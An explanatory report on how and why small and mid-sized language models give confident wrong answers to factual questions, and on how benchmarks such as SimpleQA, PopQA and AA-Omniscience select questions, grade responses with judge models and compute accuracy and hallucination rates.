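# Factual unreliability of small and mid-sized language models on ordinary questions, and how it is measured

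## How a language model answers a factual question

A language model is a computer program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Developers turn it into a chatbot by training it until the likely continuation of a question is an answer. The most capable models at any given time, called frontier models, are usually very large and run in data centres, while others are small enough for a phone, a laptop or a single server. People ask both kinds everyday questions, such as when a bridge opened, who wrote a song or which river runs through a town. The smaller models often get these questions wrong, and their wrong answers tend to sound as confident as their right ones.

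### From question to answer

When someone asks a language model what year a little-known local bridge opened, the program first splits the question into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are whole tokens, while rarer words are split into fragments. Digits and punctuation also become tokens. The splits may not fall where a reader would put them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note that the word DEEPSEEK can reach a model as D, EEP, SEE and K. When they asked DeepSeek-V3, a very large model, how many Ds the word contains, it answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. They attribute the error partly to the tokens.

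The model converts each token into a list of numbers and puts these lists through a long series of multiplications and additions with its parameters. Training sets these parameters, which number in the billions and stay fixed while the model answers. Each pass through the arithmetic gives the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

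Suppose a reply so far reads "The bridge opened in", and the model writes a year as two tokens. In this made-up example, it might assign a probability of 70% to "19", 20% to "18" and the rest to other tokens. After "19", the next pass might assign 12% to "32", 11% to "31", 9% to "34" and the rest to other years of the century. If the program always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), the reply is 1932 every time. If it picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities (sampling), the reply is 1932 about 8% of the time (0.70 × 0.12), and a second try may well produce a different year. When the reply is 1932, the user reads the same sentence, "The bridge opened in 1932", as they would if the model had assigned 99% to both tokens.

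The program never looks up the bridge or checks "1932" against a record. Kalai and colleagues found a real example when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn.

The same paper traces the errors to fitting a model to a body of text. It also points out that people speak one word at a time, so the token-by-token procedure may not be to blame in itself.

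### Where the facts come from

Everything the model produces about the bridge comes from its parameters, which training sets in two stages. The first and longer stage is pretraining, in which developers run an enormous amount of text through the model. At each position the model assigns some probability *p* to the token that comes next in the text, and the training procedure computes a penalty of −ln *p*. The penalty is about 2.1 for a token that got 12% and about 0.01 for one that got 99%. The procedure then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. If many pages give 1931 as the bridge's opening year, the shifts add up and "31" gains probability. When the text hardly mentions the bridge, the probabilities mostly reflect the opening years of bridges in general.

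The penalty measures agreement with the text, not whether the text is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the Kalai paper for general readers, notes that statements in pretraining data have no "true" or "false" labels. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of research on automated fact-checking, similarly notes that models learn inaccuracies and fiction along with facts, and have no explicit mechanism for telling them apart.

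Pretraining alone produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about a bridge, it might produce four more questions, as a quiz sheet would. Post-training trains the model to reply. Developers first train it further on example conversations. They then have it generate responses, score these by human preference or by an automatic check where one exists, and adjust the parameters to favour responses that scored well. For a smaller model, the example conversations often come from a larger one, a technique called distillation. Post-training shapes how the model answers, including how readily it outputs "I don't know".

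Many current models also write text before the answer, which developers call "thinking" or reasoning, and this can help a great deal. In the experiment on counting Ds, DeepSeek-R1, a sibling of DeepSeek-V3 that does this, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. The question contained the letters it needed, whereas a question about when a bridge opened doesn't contain the year. Thinking may bring up related facts, but it comes from the same parameters by the same procedure as the answer, so it cannot draw on anything outside the model. Users can often switch thinking on or off, and the setting matters when comparing test results.

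A closed-book question is one that a model must answer from its parameters alone. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 factual questions from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, gives models no documents or tools. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tests Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, under the same condition and with its thinking switched off. A chatbot on a website may have web search, in which case its answers are not closed-book. A model running on a phone without a signal has only its parameters to draw on.

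### Small and mid-sized models

A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, but there is no agreed upper limit for "small". *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) finds published limits of roughly 5 to 10 billion, as well as definitions based only on whether the model runs at a practical speed on consumer hardware. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a small model into a mobile app, puts the typical limit at 3 billion. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* sets it at 40 billion, and its companion page, *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*, uses "tiny" for models of up to 4 billion. Product names are an unreliable guide, since Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announces a model with 594 billion parameters. In what follows, "small" means up to about 10 billion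 parameters and "mid-sized" means about 10 to 40 billion, though other cutoffs would work as well if used consistently.

Most models of these sizes that people run themselves have open weights, which means that anyone can download the weights (roughly, the parameters) and run the model on their own machine. Google's Gemma 4 is a typical family, with five models from phone size to workstation size. Alibaba's Qwen family covers a similar range; its third generation starts at 0.6 billion parameters. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) presents that newer model as small enough for a laptop. Inkling 2 Mini and Alibaba's Qwen4 35B A3B lead the class of 4 to 40 billion parameters on general capability in Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, a later German edition of the comparison above.

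Memory is the main hardware constraint. At the standard precision each parameter takes 16 bits, or two bytes, so 12 billion parameters need about 24 GB before any overhead. Developers can store each parameter in fewer bits (quantization), at some cost in quality. Google estimates the memory needed to load each Gemma 4 model as follows, without counting the further memory that a long conversation takes up:

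| Model | Size class | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | small | 11.4 GB | 2.9 GB |
| Gemma 4 E4B | small | 17.9 GB | 4.5 GB |
| Gemma 4 12B | mid-sized | 26.7 GB | 6.7 GB |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | mid-sized | 57.7 GB | 14.4 GB |
| Gemma 4 31B | mid-sized | 69.9 GB | 17.5 GB |

The E in E2B stands for "effective" because the model computes each token with about 2 billion parameters. It also has large lookup tables, so it needs more memory than its name suggests. A mobile version reduces this to 0.84 GB for text alone. The 26B A4B is a mixture of experts, meaning it uses only some of its parameters, about 4 billion, to compute each token, but all 26 billion must be in memory. Inkling 2 Mini has the same kind of design, with about 26 billion parameters and 3 billion active, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup*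 (2026). Both count as mid-sized in this report because of their total parameter counts.

Google DeepMind offers the two E models for phones and for the Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and the other three for consumer graphics cards and workstations, though Gangwar (2026), in *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop*, describes the 12B as aimed at laptops with at least 16 GB of memory. By the table's figures, that means a compressed version. Google measured E2B at 56 tokens a second on an iPhone 17 Pro, well above reading speed, and at 8 tokens a second even on a Raspberry Pi 5.

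People accept a weaker model because it works offline, has no per-token fee, and can keep private text on the device. *On-device System of Compositional Multi-tasking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives personal messages as the obvious example of such text, and adds that service providers also save money when the model runs on the customer's phone. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), which compares compact models with frontier ones, warns that logging, telemetry and poor disk security can still expose what a user types.

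### Correct, wrong, abstained

A model asked a closed-book question with one right answer can answer correctly, answer incorrectly, or abstain, which means declining to answer because it does not know. Counting only right answers does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. In one example from OpenAI, two of its models answered 22% and 24% of a set of factual questions correctly, but the first answered 26% incorrectly and abstained on about half, while the second answered 75% incorrectly.

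Some answers are hard to classify. One question in AA-Omniscience asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so a reply of 28.0 is wrong. A reply of 25 is accurate but too coarse, and Jackson and colleagues have a fourth label, "partially correct", for such replies. Abstentions can also contain errors. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that do not exist, where abstaining is the right response. Its researchers manually checked 64 abstentions and found that 11 contained false or invented information about related matters. The sample is small, and questions about non-existent things may invite this more than questions about real things do, but the result shows that a reply that begins with "I don't know" can still include false information.

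### Kinds of failure, and the word "hallucination"

The most important failure for this report is the confident but false answer, such as "The bridge opened in 1932" when it opened in another year. Such an answer is fluent, on topic, and in the right format. Language models also fail in several other ways that are easy to confuse with this one.

One kind of failure is incoherent output. *Less Is More* describes small models that stopped in the middle of a token, or translated the labels in a data file that the app needed in English. Software can often catch these faults because the output's format is broken. The same models also produced correctly formatted data with wrong values, which a format check can't catch.

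An error copied from false training text is harder to separate from other errors, because it looks like any other wrong answer and a closed-book test scores it the same way. If a popular website misdates the bridge, a model may reproduce that date. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out" and note that post-training removes some of these errors, particularly common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Terven and colleagues point out that a wrong answer need not come from guessing. A model may also give the same copied wrong year on every attempt, whereas an invented year is more likely to vary.

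A summary is unfaithful if it doesn't match the document it summarizes. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary saying that the regulator rejected it. A summary can also be true but unfaithful, for example if a leaflet misprints a date and the summary gives the right one without noting the correction.

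A model that refuses a question for safety reasons, such as how to make a poison, may well have the answer in its parameters. Such a refusal is therefore not an abstention in the sense above, although a careless grader could record it as one.

Writers have used "hallucination" for nearly all of these except the refusal. OpenAI defines it as a plausible but false statement. Another common definition is text with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. An error copied from a bad website is a hallucination under OpenAI's definition but not under this one. Many papers distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the text the user supplied, from extrinsic ones, whose errors go beyond that text. Others use the terms faithfulness and factuality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reviews these shifts and agrees with researchers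 who would separate hallucination from factuality entirely. On this view, judging factuality requires an outside source of truth, while hallucination concerns only whether a response matches the evidence the model was supposed to use. The paper notes that comparing results across benchmarks therefore partly means comparing definitions.

OpenAI's "rate of hallucination" is the share of all questions that a model gets wrong. Jackson and colleagues instead divide the number of wrong answers by the number of responses that were not correct, which measures how often a model answers anyway when it does not have the right answer. By that measure, the 75% in OpenAI's example becomes about 99%. Below, "hallucination rate" has only the second meaning, and a false answer to a factual question is simply called a wrong answer.

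## What counts as an ordinary question

A model's share of wrong answers depends on the questions as well as on the model, so a claim such as "small models get ordinary questions wrong" needs a definition of "ordinary". The word has at least four meanings. A question can be ordinary because many people ask it, because it is about something well known, because people find it easy, or because answering it takes no professional training.

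### Four examples

"What is the capital of France?" is ordinary in all four senses. Most other questions are ordinary in only some of them.

Asking for a minor actor's birthday calls for no special training, since the answer is only a date. But few people ask for it, few web pages mention the actor, and almost nobody knows the date. The question is easy for someone who can look it up on a phone in seconds, but close to impossible to answer from memory. The fair comparison for a closed-book test is with a person answering from memory, though a user choosing between the model and a web search will care more about how the model compares with looking it up.

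Many people ask "When is my tax return due?" every year. The question is familiar, but the answer depends on the country, the year and the kind of taxpayer. The owner of a small company may need an accountant to answer it, even if an employee may know the date by heart. Deadlines also change, so a model might give a date that was right when its training text was written but is now wrong.

The last example is a trick question. Someone who lives 50 metres from a car wash and wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive there. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the question to a post on the social network Mastodon, whose author had tried it on ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity. All four recommended walking. The question is about familiar things and most adults would find it easy, but hardly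 anyone would ask it seriously.

### Where the main question sets fit

Researchers usually measure factual accuracy with ready-made sets of questions and reference answers. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains about 95,000 question-answer pairs collected from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. Some questions are easy, such as "What is solid CO2 commonly called?" Others would be hard for most people, such as which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War (*The Guns of Navarone*). The researchers dropped questions of fewer than four tokens because these were mostly too simple or too vague. They reported a human score of about 80%, but their annotator had documents to read, so the score does not measure how many answers people know from memory.

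Natural Questions is closer to what people want to know because it consists of real Google searches. In *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues took queries that several users had typed within a short period. They kept only those that had at least eight words, matched certain grammatical patterns and returned a Wikipedia page in the top five results. Annotators then looked for the answer on that page. They rejected 14% of the queries as bad questions, such as ambiguous ones or requests for opinions. They found a short answer or a yes or no for 36%, including one about whether a phone can make and receive calls in airplane mode. A closed-book test needs short reference answers, so it can use only about a third of the set. These are long, popular queries that a Wikipedia page can answer in a few words. This selection could easily exclude a question about this year's tax deadline.

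PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), rates the popularity of each question's subject by its monthly Wikipedia page views. The paper found that the subjects in Natural Questions and similar sets were mostly popular ones. It instead drew facts at random from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into questions with templates for 16 kinds of fact, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. Popularity made a large difference to the accuracy of the models tested, which are now outdated. GPT-3, the strongest of them, answered 35% of all the questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. Even that 19% may include correct guesses, because some kinds of fact are easy to guess, such as nationality, which a person's name often suggests.

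Things that nobody has written about are at the far end of this scale. The invented concepts in *PhantomBench* have no exact match in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens, and the researchers argue that they can stand in for very rare real ones. Among six models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B treated the invented concept as real in 7.3% of its responses, and Gemma 3 12B did so in 73.3%.

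SimpleQA has a misleading name. The people OpenAI hired to write its 4,326 short questions saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong, according to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). One question asks on what day Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified Gold. The singer is famous, but the date is obscure, so the popularity of a subject is only a rough guide to how well known a fact about it is. The questions are simple for someone with a web browser. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) reports that another hired worker answered 1,000 of them as a check and matched the reference answer 94.4% of the time.

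The questions in AA-Omniscience are not meant to be ordinary in any of the four senses. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, across 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. A program generated the questions from authoritative sources, and the team tested them on frontier models to make sure the final set was hard enough. One question is which 2020 Privy Council case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law.

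The table gives a rough placement of each set, with the car-wash type of puzzle added for comparison.

| Questions | Often asked | Well-known subject | Easy for a person | No expertise needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | some | mostly | for keen quizzers | yes |
| Natural Questions | yes | mostly | mostly, with a search | mostly |
| PopQA | rarely | from famous to obscure | with a search | yes |
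| SimpleQA | rarely | mixed | with a search | yes |
| AA-Omniscience | by professionals | rarely | no | no |
| Car-wash puzzles | rarely | yes | yes | yes |

### What selecting hard questions does to the error rate

An error rate measured on SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience differs from the rate users encounter, because the makers removed questions that strong models answered correctly. Suppose people ask a model 1,000 questions, and it has a 2% chance of getting each of the 800 easy ones wrong and a 60% chance for each of the 200 hard ones. It will get about 16 + 120 = 136 wrong, an error rate of 13.6%, compared with 60% on the hard questions alone.

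Now suppose a test maker gives the same 1,000 questions to a second model with the same strengths and weaknesses, and keeps only the ones it gets wrong. About 16 easy questions and 120 hard ones remain. On average, the first model would get 16 × 0.02 + 120 × 0.60, or about 72, of these 136 questions wrong. Its error rate is now 53%, although neither the model nor its users have changed.

In general, let *e* be the chance that the tested model gets a question wrong, and *s* the chance that the test maker keeps the question. Then

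error rate on the test = average of *e* + covariance of *e* and *s* ÷ average of *s*,

where the averages and the covariance run over the questions that users ask. If the selection has nothing to do with difficulty, the covariance is zero and the test gives the user's error rate. If the test maker prefers questions that models fail, the covariance is positive and the test gives a higher rate.

The formula covers only filtering existing questions. People who write questions under such a rule will also learn to look for obscure facts, which moves the set still further from everyday use. Choosing questions that one company's models get wrong could also make the set unfairly hard for those models alone. Wei and colleagues checked for this by testing models from Anthropic, a competitor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly, compared with 38.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the questions seem to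 be hard for large models generally.

SimpleQA scores are harder to interpret for small models, because the set has few of the questions that GPT-4 reliably answered in 2024, and these are probably the ones that matter most to a person using a small model on a phone. A small model may know many of those answers or few of them, and its SimpleQA score isn't enough to tell which. Late in building the set, Wei and colleagues replaced one of the four GPT-4 models with the weaker GPT-3.5 so that it would contain somewhat easier questions and reveal more about smaller models. GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, still got 90.5% of the questions wrong, but that figure doesn't measure how often it was wrong in daily use.

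Hard questions are still useful because they separate strong models that would all score near 100% on an easier set, and because they give a model many occasions to answer "I don't know". But Jackson and colleagues warn that their grouping of models by knowledge and reliability may not hold on easier or harder questions.

### Small models on quiz and search questions

TriviaQA and Natural Questions do not have this kind of filter. Wei and colleagues called both "saturated" in 2024, meaning that the best models already scored too high on them to be told apart. Researchers still use both sets to test smaller models. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) applied them to open-weight models with 1.5, 7 and 20 billion parameters, alongside OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2.

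The smallest current models still score far below the maximum on TriviaQA. *System X* (2026) reports that Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered 12.0% of 300 TriviaQA questions correctly after seeing five worked examples. An earlier paper had reported 4.0% for the same model on the same number of questions. The *System X* researchers could not find the procedural difference behind the gap. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 12 right answers and 36, so details of the test setup apparently tripled the score. Small differences between published scores for small models therefore deserve little trust unless the same team ran both tests.

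Models of about 8 billion parameters do better. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested a range of them on everyday trivia in six languages. Accuracy varied by model and language, from 30–33% for LLM-JP-8B to 50–57% for Llama-3-8B. Even 57% is poor for someone who wants a fact and cannot tell which answers are right, though some of these scores would be respectable in a pub quiz.

### Questions that people really asked

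Quiz questions are not a sample of what people ask. Some teams have instead started from search logs or audience questions, but they tested large models, most of which could search the web.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, come closest to a closed-book test on real questions. From about 308,000 queries in Chinese search logs, they kept the 12,165 that could be answered yes or no, that evidence could settle, and that had a passage containing the answer. Health was the most common topic. Three large models (Qwen-Max, GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-R1) had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" without searching. The team compared them with three search engines and those engines' AI summaries.

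When the nine systems gave a definite answer, they were right 73% to 79% of the time. But a program that always answered "yes" would have been right on 69% of the questions, because "yes" was the correct answer to 8,385 of them. All three models were less accurate when the correct answer was "no" (below 65%) than when it was "yes" (above 77%).

The models differed more in how often they answered. Qwen-Max gave a definite answer to only 42.7% of the questions, so it was right on about 34% of them, wrong on 9% and uncertain on 57%. Across all questions, including undecided ones, the three models were right on 34% to 55% and the AI summaries on 56% to 61%. The search engines were right on 62% to 72%, if the user accepts the first result that gives a definite answer. Some of the errors may be in the answer key, because DeepSeek-R1 produced it by reading the passages and people checked only samples.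 The prompt also offered "uncertain" as a choice, which an ordinary chat does not.

News questions are harder to mark as simply right or wrong. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. They chose 30 questions from real audience searches without regard to difficulty, and put them to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. All four could search the web. Journalists rated 2,709 responses and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. In many cases the problem was with sources, such as a link that did not support the claim. Significant accuracy problems, including misquotation, affected 20% of responses.

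The journalists found fewer problems in responses to plainer questions. Excluding sourcing problems, they flagged 9% of responses on how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup, but 47% on how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, a figure that kept changing. They judged each response as a whole, so even the 9% is not a wrong-answer rate. A response that gave the right number of countries could still be flagged for missing context or for another claim. The assistants have also changed since then. ChatGPT's free version, for example, ran on GPT-4o at the time.

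Checks of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, show how much the choice of questions matters. The company Oumi typed SimpleQA questions into Google for the *New York Times*. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% of the overviews were correct in October 2025 and 91% the following February, after Google had moved to a newer model. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, explains that the 91% is based on 1,609 overviews, because Oumi left out those whose cited passages it could not retrieve.

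Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Webb replied that Google's models score about the same on SimpleQA Verified, a smaller version with checked answers. This addresses the errors, but the smaller version still takes its questions from the same unusual set. A 91% score on questions that people wrote so that models without search would fail mostly shows how much search helps, and is almost no evidence of how a small model performs offline.

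Oumi also compared the overviews with the pages they cited. According to Webb, the pages did not support about 33% of 4,876 claims, though some of these may still be true.

### Easy puzzles that models fail

The car-wash question has led to larger collections of similar questions. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 that an average adult should be able to answer within seconds. One is whether to google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider when the internet connection is down. Eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered each question ten times, without search. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking on, was right 80.3% of the time, and GPT-4o only 39.7%. Every model got the same three questions wrong all ten times. Those three may be real blind spots, or they may be less obvious than intended. Tang did not test people on the questions, so it is unclear which.

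Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, went further in selecting for failure. Each of their 1,145 items contains an impossible step, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among numbers that make the item look like a calculation problem. A strong model attempted each draft. If it noticed the impossible step, the researchers' program rewrote the item to make the step less conspicuous, and an item entered the final set only after a model had failed it. Of 12 large models, the best avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases and the worst in 8.8%. Because the items were selected for failure, neither number measures how often models fail in everyday use, as Wu and colleagues also note.

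The wording around a puzzle can affect the answer as much as the choice of model. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 attempts when given only short instructions on how to reason. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt like those used in commercial products, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 attempts with one version and 6 of 20 with another.

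None of these puzzle tests included a model small enough for a phone or laptop, and they concern a different kind of error from a wrong birthday. When Wu and colleagues asked models for the relevant piece of common sense outside the task, the models could usually supply it. But rewording a question about a minor actor's birthday will not help if the model's parameters don't contain the date.

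## How answers are graded

A model's measured error rate depends on who grades its answers and how. In most current tests, another language model grades each response by comparing it with a reference answer. SimpleQA is a good example because Wei and colleagues described each step of the procedure, and several later tests reuse their grading instructions.

### Writing and checking SimpleQA

OpenAI hired people, whom it calls AI trainers, to write SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Each question had to be one that a model got wrong, and it needed a reference answer and a web page supporting that answer. The wording had to allow only one answer, and that answer could not change over time. For example, a trainer could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right, but could ask which city they met in. Trainers also had to write "what year"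 or "what date" instead of "when", and questions about a television series usually had to name a season.

ChatGPT checked the draft questions for rule violations, such as a missing unit, and trainers revised those that failed. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first answer. A question stayed in the set only if the two answers matched, the second trainer agreed that it had a single answer that would not change over time, and the two trainers' sources came from at least two websites.

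In the final check, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions. The grading model rejected 56 of those answers, and Wei and colleagues examined them all. In 15 cases the grading model was wrong. In 13 the trainer had made a mistake, such as giving only a year when the question also asked for the month. The other 28 questions had real faults. Some were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. For others, reputable websites gave different answers, such as for when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. The researchers therefore estimate that about 3% of the set is faulty. The true share could be higher, because this check misses any error that all three trainers copied from the same page, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions.

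### The judge model

To grade a response, a program sends the question, the reference answer and the response to a second language model, often called the judge, along with instructions and worked examples. The judge for SimpleQA was a version of ChatGPT. It replies with one of three grades:

- **Correct**: the response contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.
- **Incorrect**: some part of the response contradicts the reference answer, even tentatively.
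- **Not attempted**: the response doesn't give the whole reference answer, but doesn't contradict it either.

One question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names him and adds the minutes of his goals is correct. A response that also names Virgil van Dijk is incorrect, even if it expresses doubt about van Dijk. A suggestion to look the match up online counts as not attempted.

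"Not attempted" is the closest grade to an abstention in this scheme, but the two differ slightly. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, points out that the grade depends on how the judge reads a reply, so a model can receive it without saying that it is abstaining. Under the grading instructions, "around 100k" counts as not attempted when the reference answer is 120,000, because it is too vague to confirm or contradict that figure.

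### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, reduced the set to 1,000 questions. They had found it repetitive and uneven. It contained 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, so this one subject made up 2.7% of every model's score. About a third of all the answers were dates. The researchers filtered the set in stages:

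| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source websites limit use by AI developers | 1,855 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
| Remove ambiguous questions and those with conflicting sources | 1,073 |
| Remove questions that all the leading models tested got right | 1,000 |

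The step for ambiguity and conflicting sources removed 145 of 1,218 questions (12%), far more than the 3% that Wei and colleagues had estimated to be faulty. Part of the difference probably comes from the earlier steps, in which Haas and colleagues preferred to keep questions that three leading models had all got wrong. Models are very likely to be marked wrong on a question whose reference answer is false, so any test that selects for difficulty also tends to select faulty questions.

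They also changed how the judge grades numbers. The original instructions required a number to match the reference answer to its last significant figure. One model gave 2,111,532 as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the judge marked this incorrect because the reference answer was 2,111,578. The new reference answers include an acceptable range. Typically, counts of up to 50 must be exact, medium-sized quantities may be off by about 1%, and those above 10,000 by about 5%. On the same 1,073 questions, this change alone raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model, from 56.5% to 58.4%.

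To find other weak points, the researchers had the original judge grade each response ten times with a lot of randomness, and read the responses whose grades varied most. Many were correct answers with added details, or evasive replies that did not clearly admit ignorance. The new instructions tell the judge to grade only the part that answers the question. They also class a list of guesses as not attempted instead of incorrect. For example, a model asked to name Obama's children might offer three possible pairs of names without choosing one.

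Models score about the same on average on both versions, because removing faulty questions raised scores about as much as removing easy ones lowered them. But scores on the smaller set are less precise. For a model with 10% accuracy, the margin of sampling error is about ±1.9 percentage points with 1,000 questions and ±0.9 with 4,326.

### From grades to rates

Scores are calculated from the number of responses that receive each grade. Let *c* be the number of correct responses, *i* the incorrect ones, *p* the partially correct ones and *a* the abstentions, and let *N* be their total. SimpleQA has no grade for partially correct answers, so *p* = 0 there.

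Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Model A gets 40 right and 45 wrong, and abstains on 15. Model B gets 25 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 60.

| Rate | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* / *N* | 40% | 25% |
| Wrong-answer rate | *i* / *N* | 45% | 15% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | *c* / (*c* + *i*) | 47.1% | 62.5% |
| F-score (when *p* = 0) | 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *a*) | 43.2% | 35.7% |
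| Hallucination rate | *i* / (*i* + *p* + *a*) | 75% | 20% |
| Non-hallucination rate | (*p* + *a*) / (*i* + *p* + *a*) | 25% | 80% |

Model A is better on accuracy and F-score, and Model B is better on the other four measures. Someone who checks every answer might prefer Model A, while someone who acts on the answers without checking would be safer with Model B. The ranking of real models also depends on the measure. In the SimpleQA results, GPT-4o had higher accuracy than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it got 60.8% of the questions wrong, compared with 36.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

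The F-score combines accuracy with accuracy on attempted questions by taking their harmonic mean, which is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

F = 2 / [(*c* + *i* + *a*)/*c* + (*c* + *i*)/*c*] = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *a*).

A model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that answers 19% of all questions correctly, and is right on 80% of those it attempts, has about the same score.

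Wei and colleagues note that a model raises its expected F-score by guessing whenever it has at least a 50% chance of being right, but guesses much less likely to be right can also raise it. If D is 2*c* + 2*i* + *a*, abstaining on one more question gives a score of 2*c*/(D + 1), while guessing with probability *q* of being right gives an expected score of 2(*c* + *q*)/(D + 2). Guessing is better when *q* is greater than *c*/(D + 1), which is half the score from abstaining. A small model with an F-score of 10% therefore gains from any guess with more than about a 5% chance of being right.

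The hallucination rate leaves out the correct answers, so it is easy to misread without the accuracy beside it. The two together give the wrong-answer rate. The share of responses that are not correct is 1 − accuracy, or (*i* + *p* + *a*)/*N*. Multiplying this by the hallucination rate, *i*/(*i* + *p* + *a*), leaves *i*/*N*, so

wrong-answer rate = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

Model A answered 0.60 × 0.75 = 45% of the questions wrongly. The equation is useful when a publisher reports only accuracy and the hallucination rate. Jackson and colleagues reported an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly (0.84 × 0.26).

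The equation also shows why the same hallucination rate means more wrong answers from a less accurate model. At a rate of 60%, a model with 80% accuracy gives 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, and one with 20% accuracy gives 48. A higher hallucination rate can also go with fewer wrong answers. A model with 90 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 2 abstentions has a hallucination rate of 80%, four times Model B's, but gives about half as many wrong answers.

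Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition of that test, describes the hallucination rate as how often a model answers wrongly when it should have abstained. This is slightly too strong, because the formula counts reasonable attempts that turn out wrong the same way as wild guesses. A model with a 90% chance of being right often has good reason to answer, but it will still be wrong one time in ten.

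The non-hallucination rate is one minus the hallucination rate, so higher is better, which makes it convenient for composite scores. According to Raschka, who writes about machine learning, it makes up 5% of the current Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and accuracy on the same questions makes up 10%.

### Errors in the answer key

Any mistakes in the reference answers affect all of these rates. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, found an outdated answer in a widely used Arabic test, which gave the number of NATO members as 15, although the alliance now has 32. Another item offered three equally plausible options but accepted only one. The Jais team had three judge models examine 15 sets of Arabic test questions, and removed the 5.3% of items that all three flagged. Requiring all three to agree makes it less likely that good questions are removed, but it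 leaves in any faulty ones that only one or two judges flagged.

Wrong reference answers lower the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones, so they are a minor problem when small models are tested on hard questions. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that would have answered 90% of those questions correctly loses about 2.7 percentage points of accuracy, while one that would have answered 10% correctly loses about 0.3.

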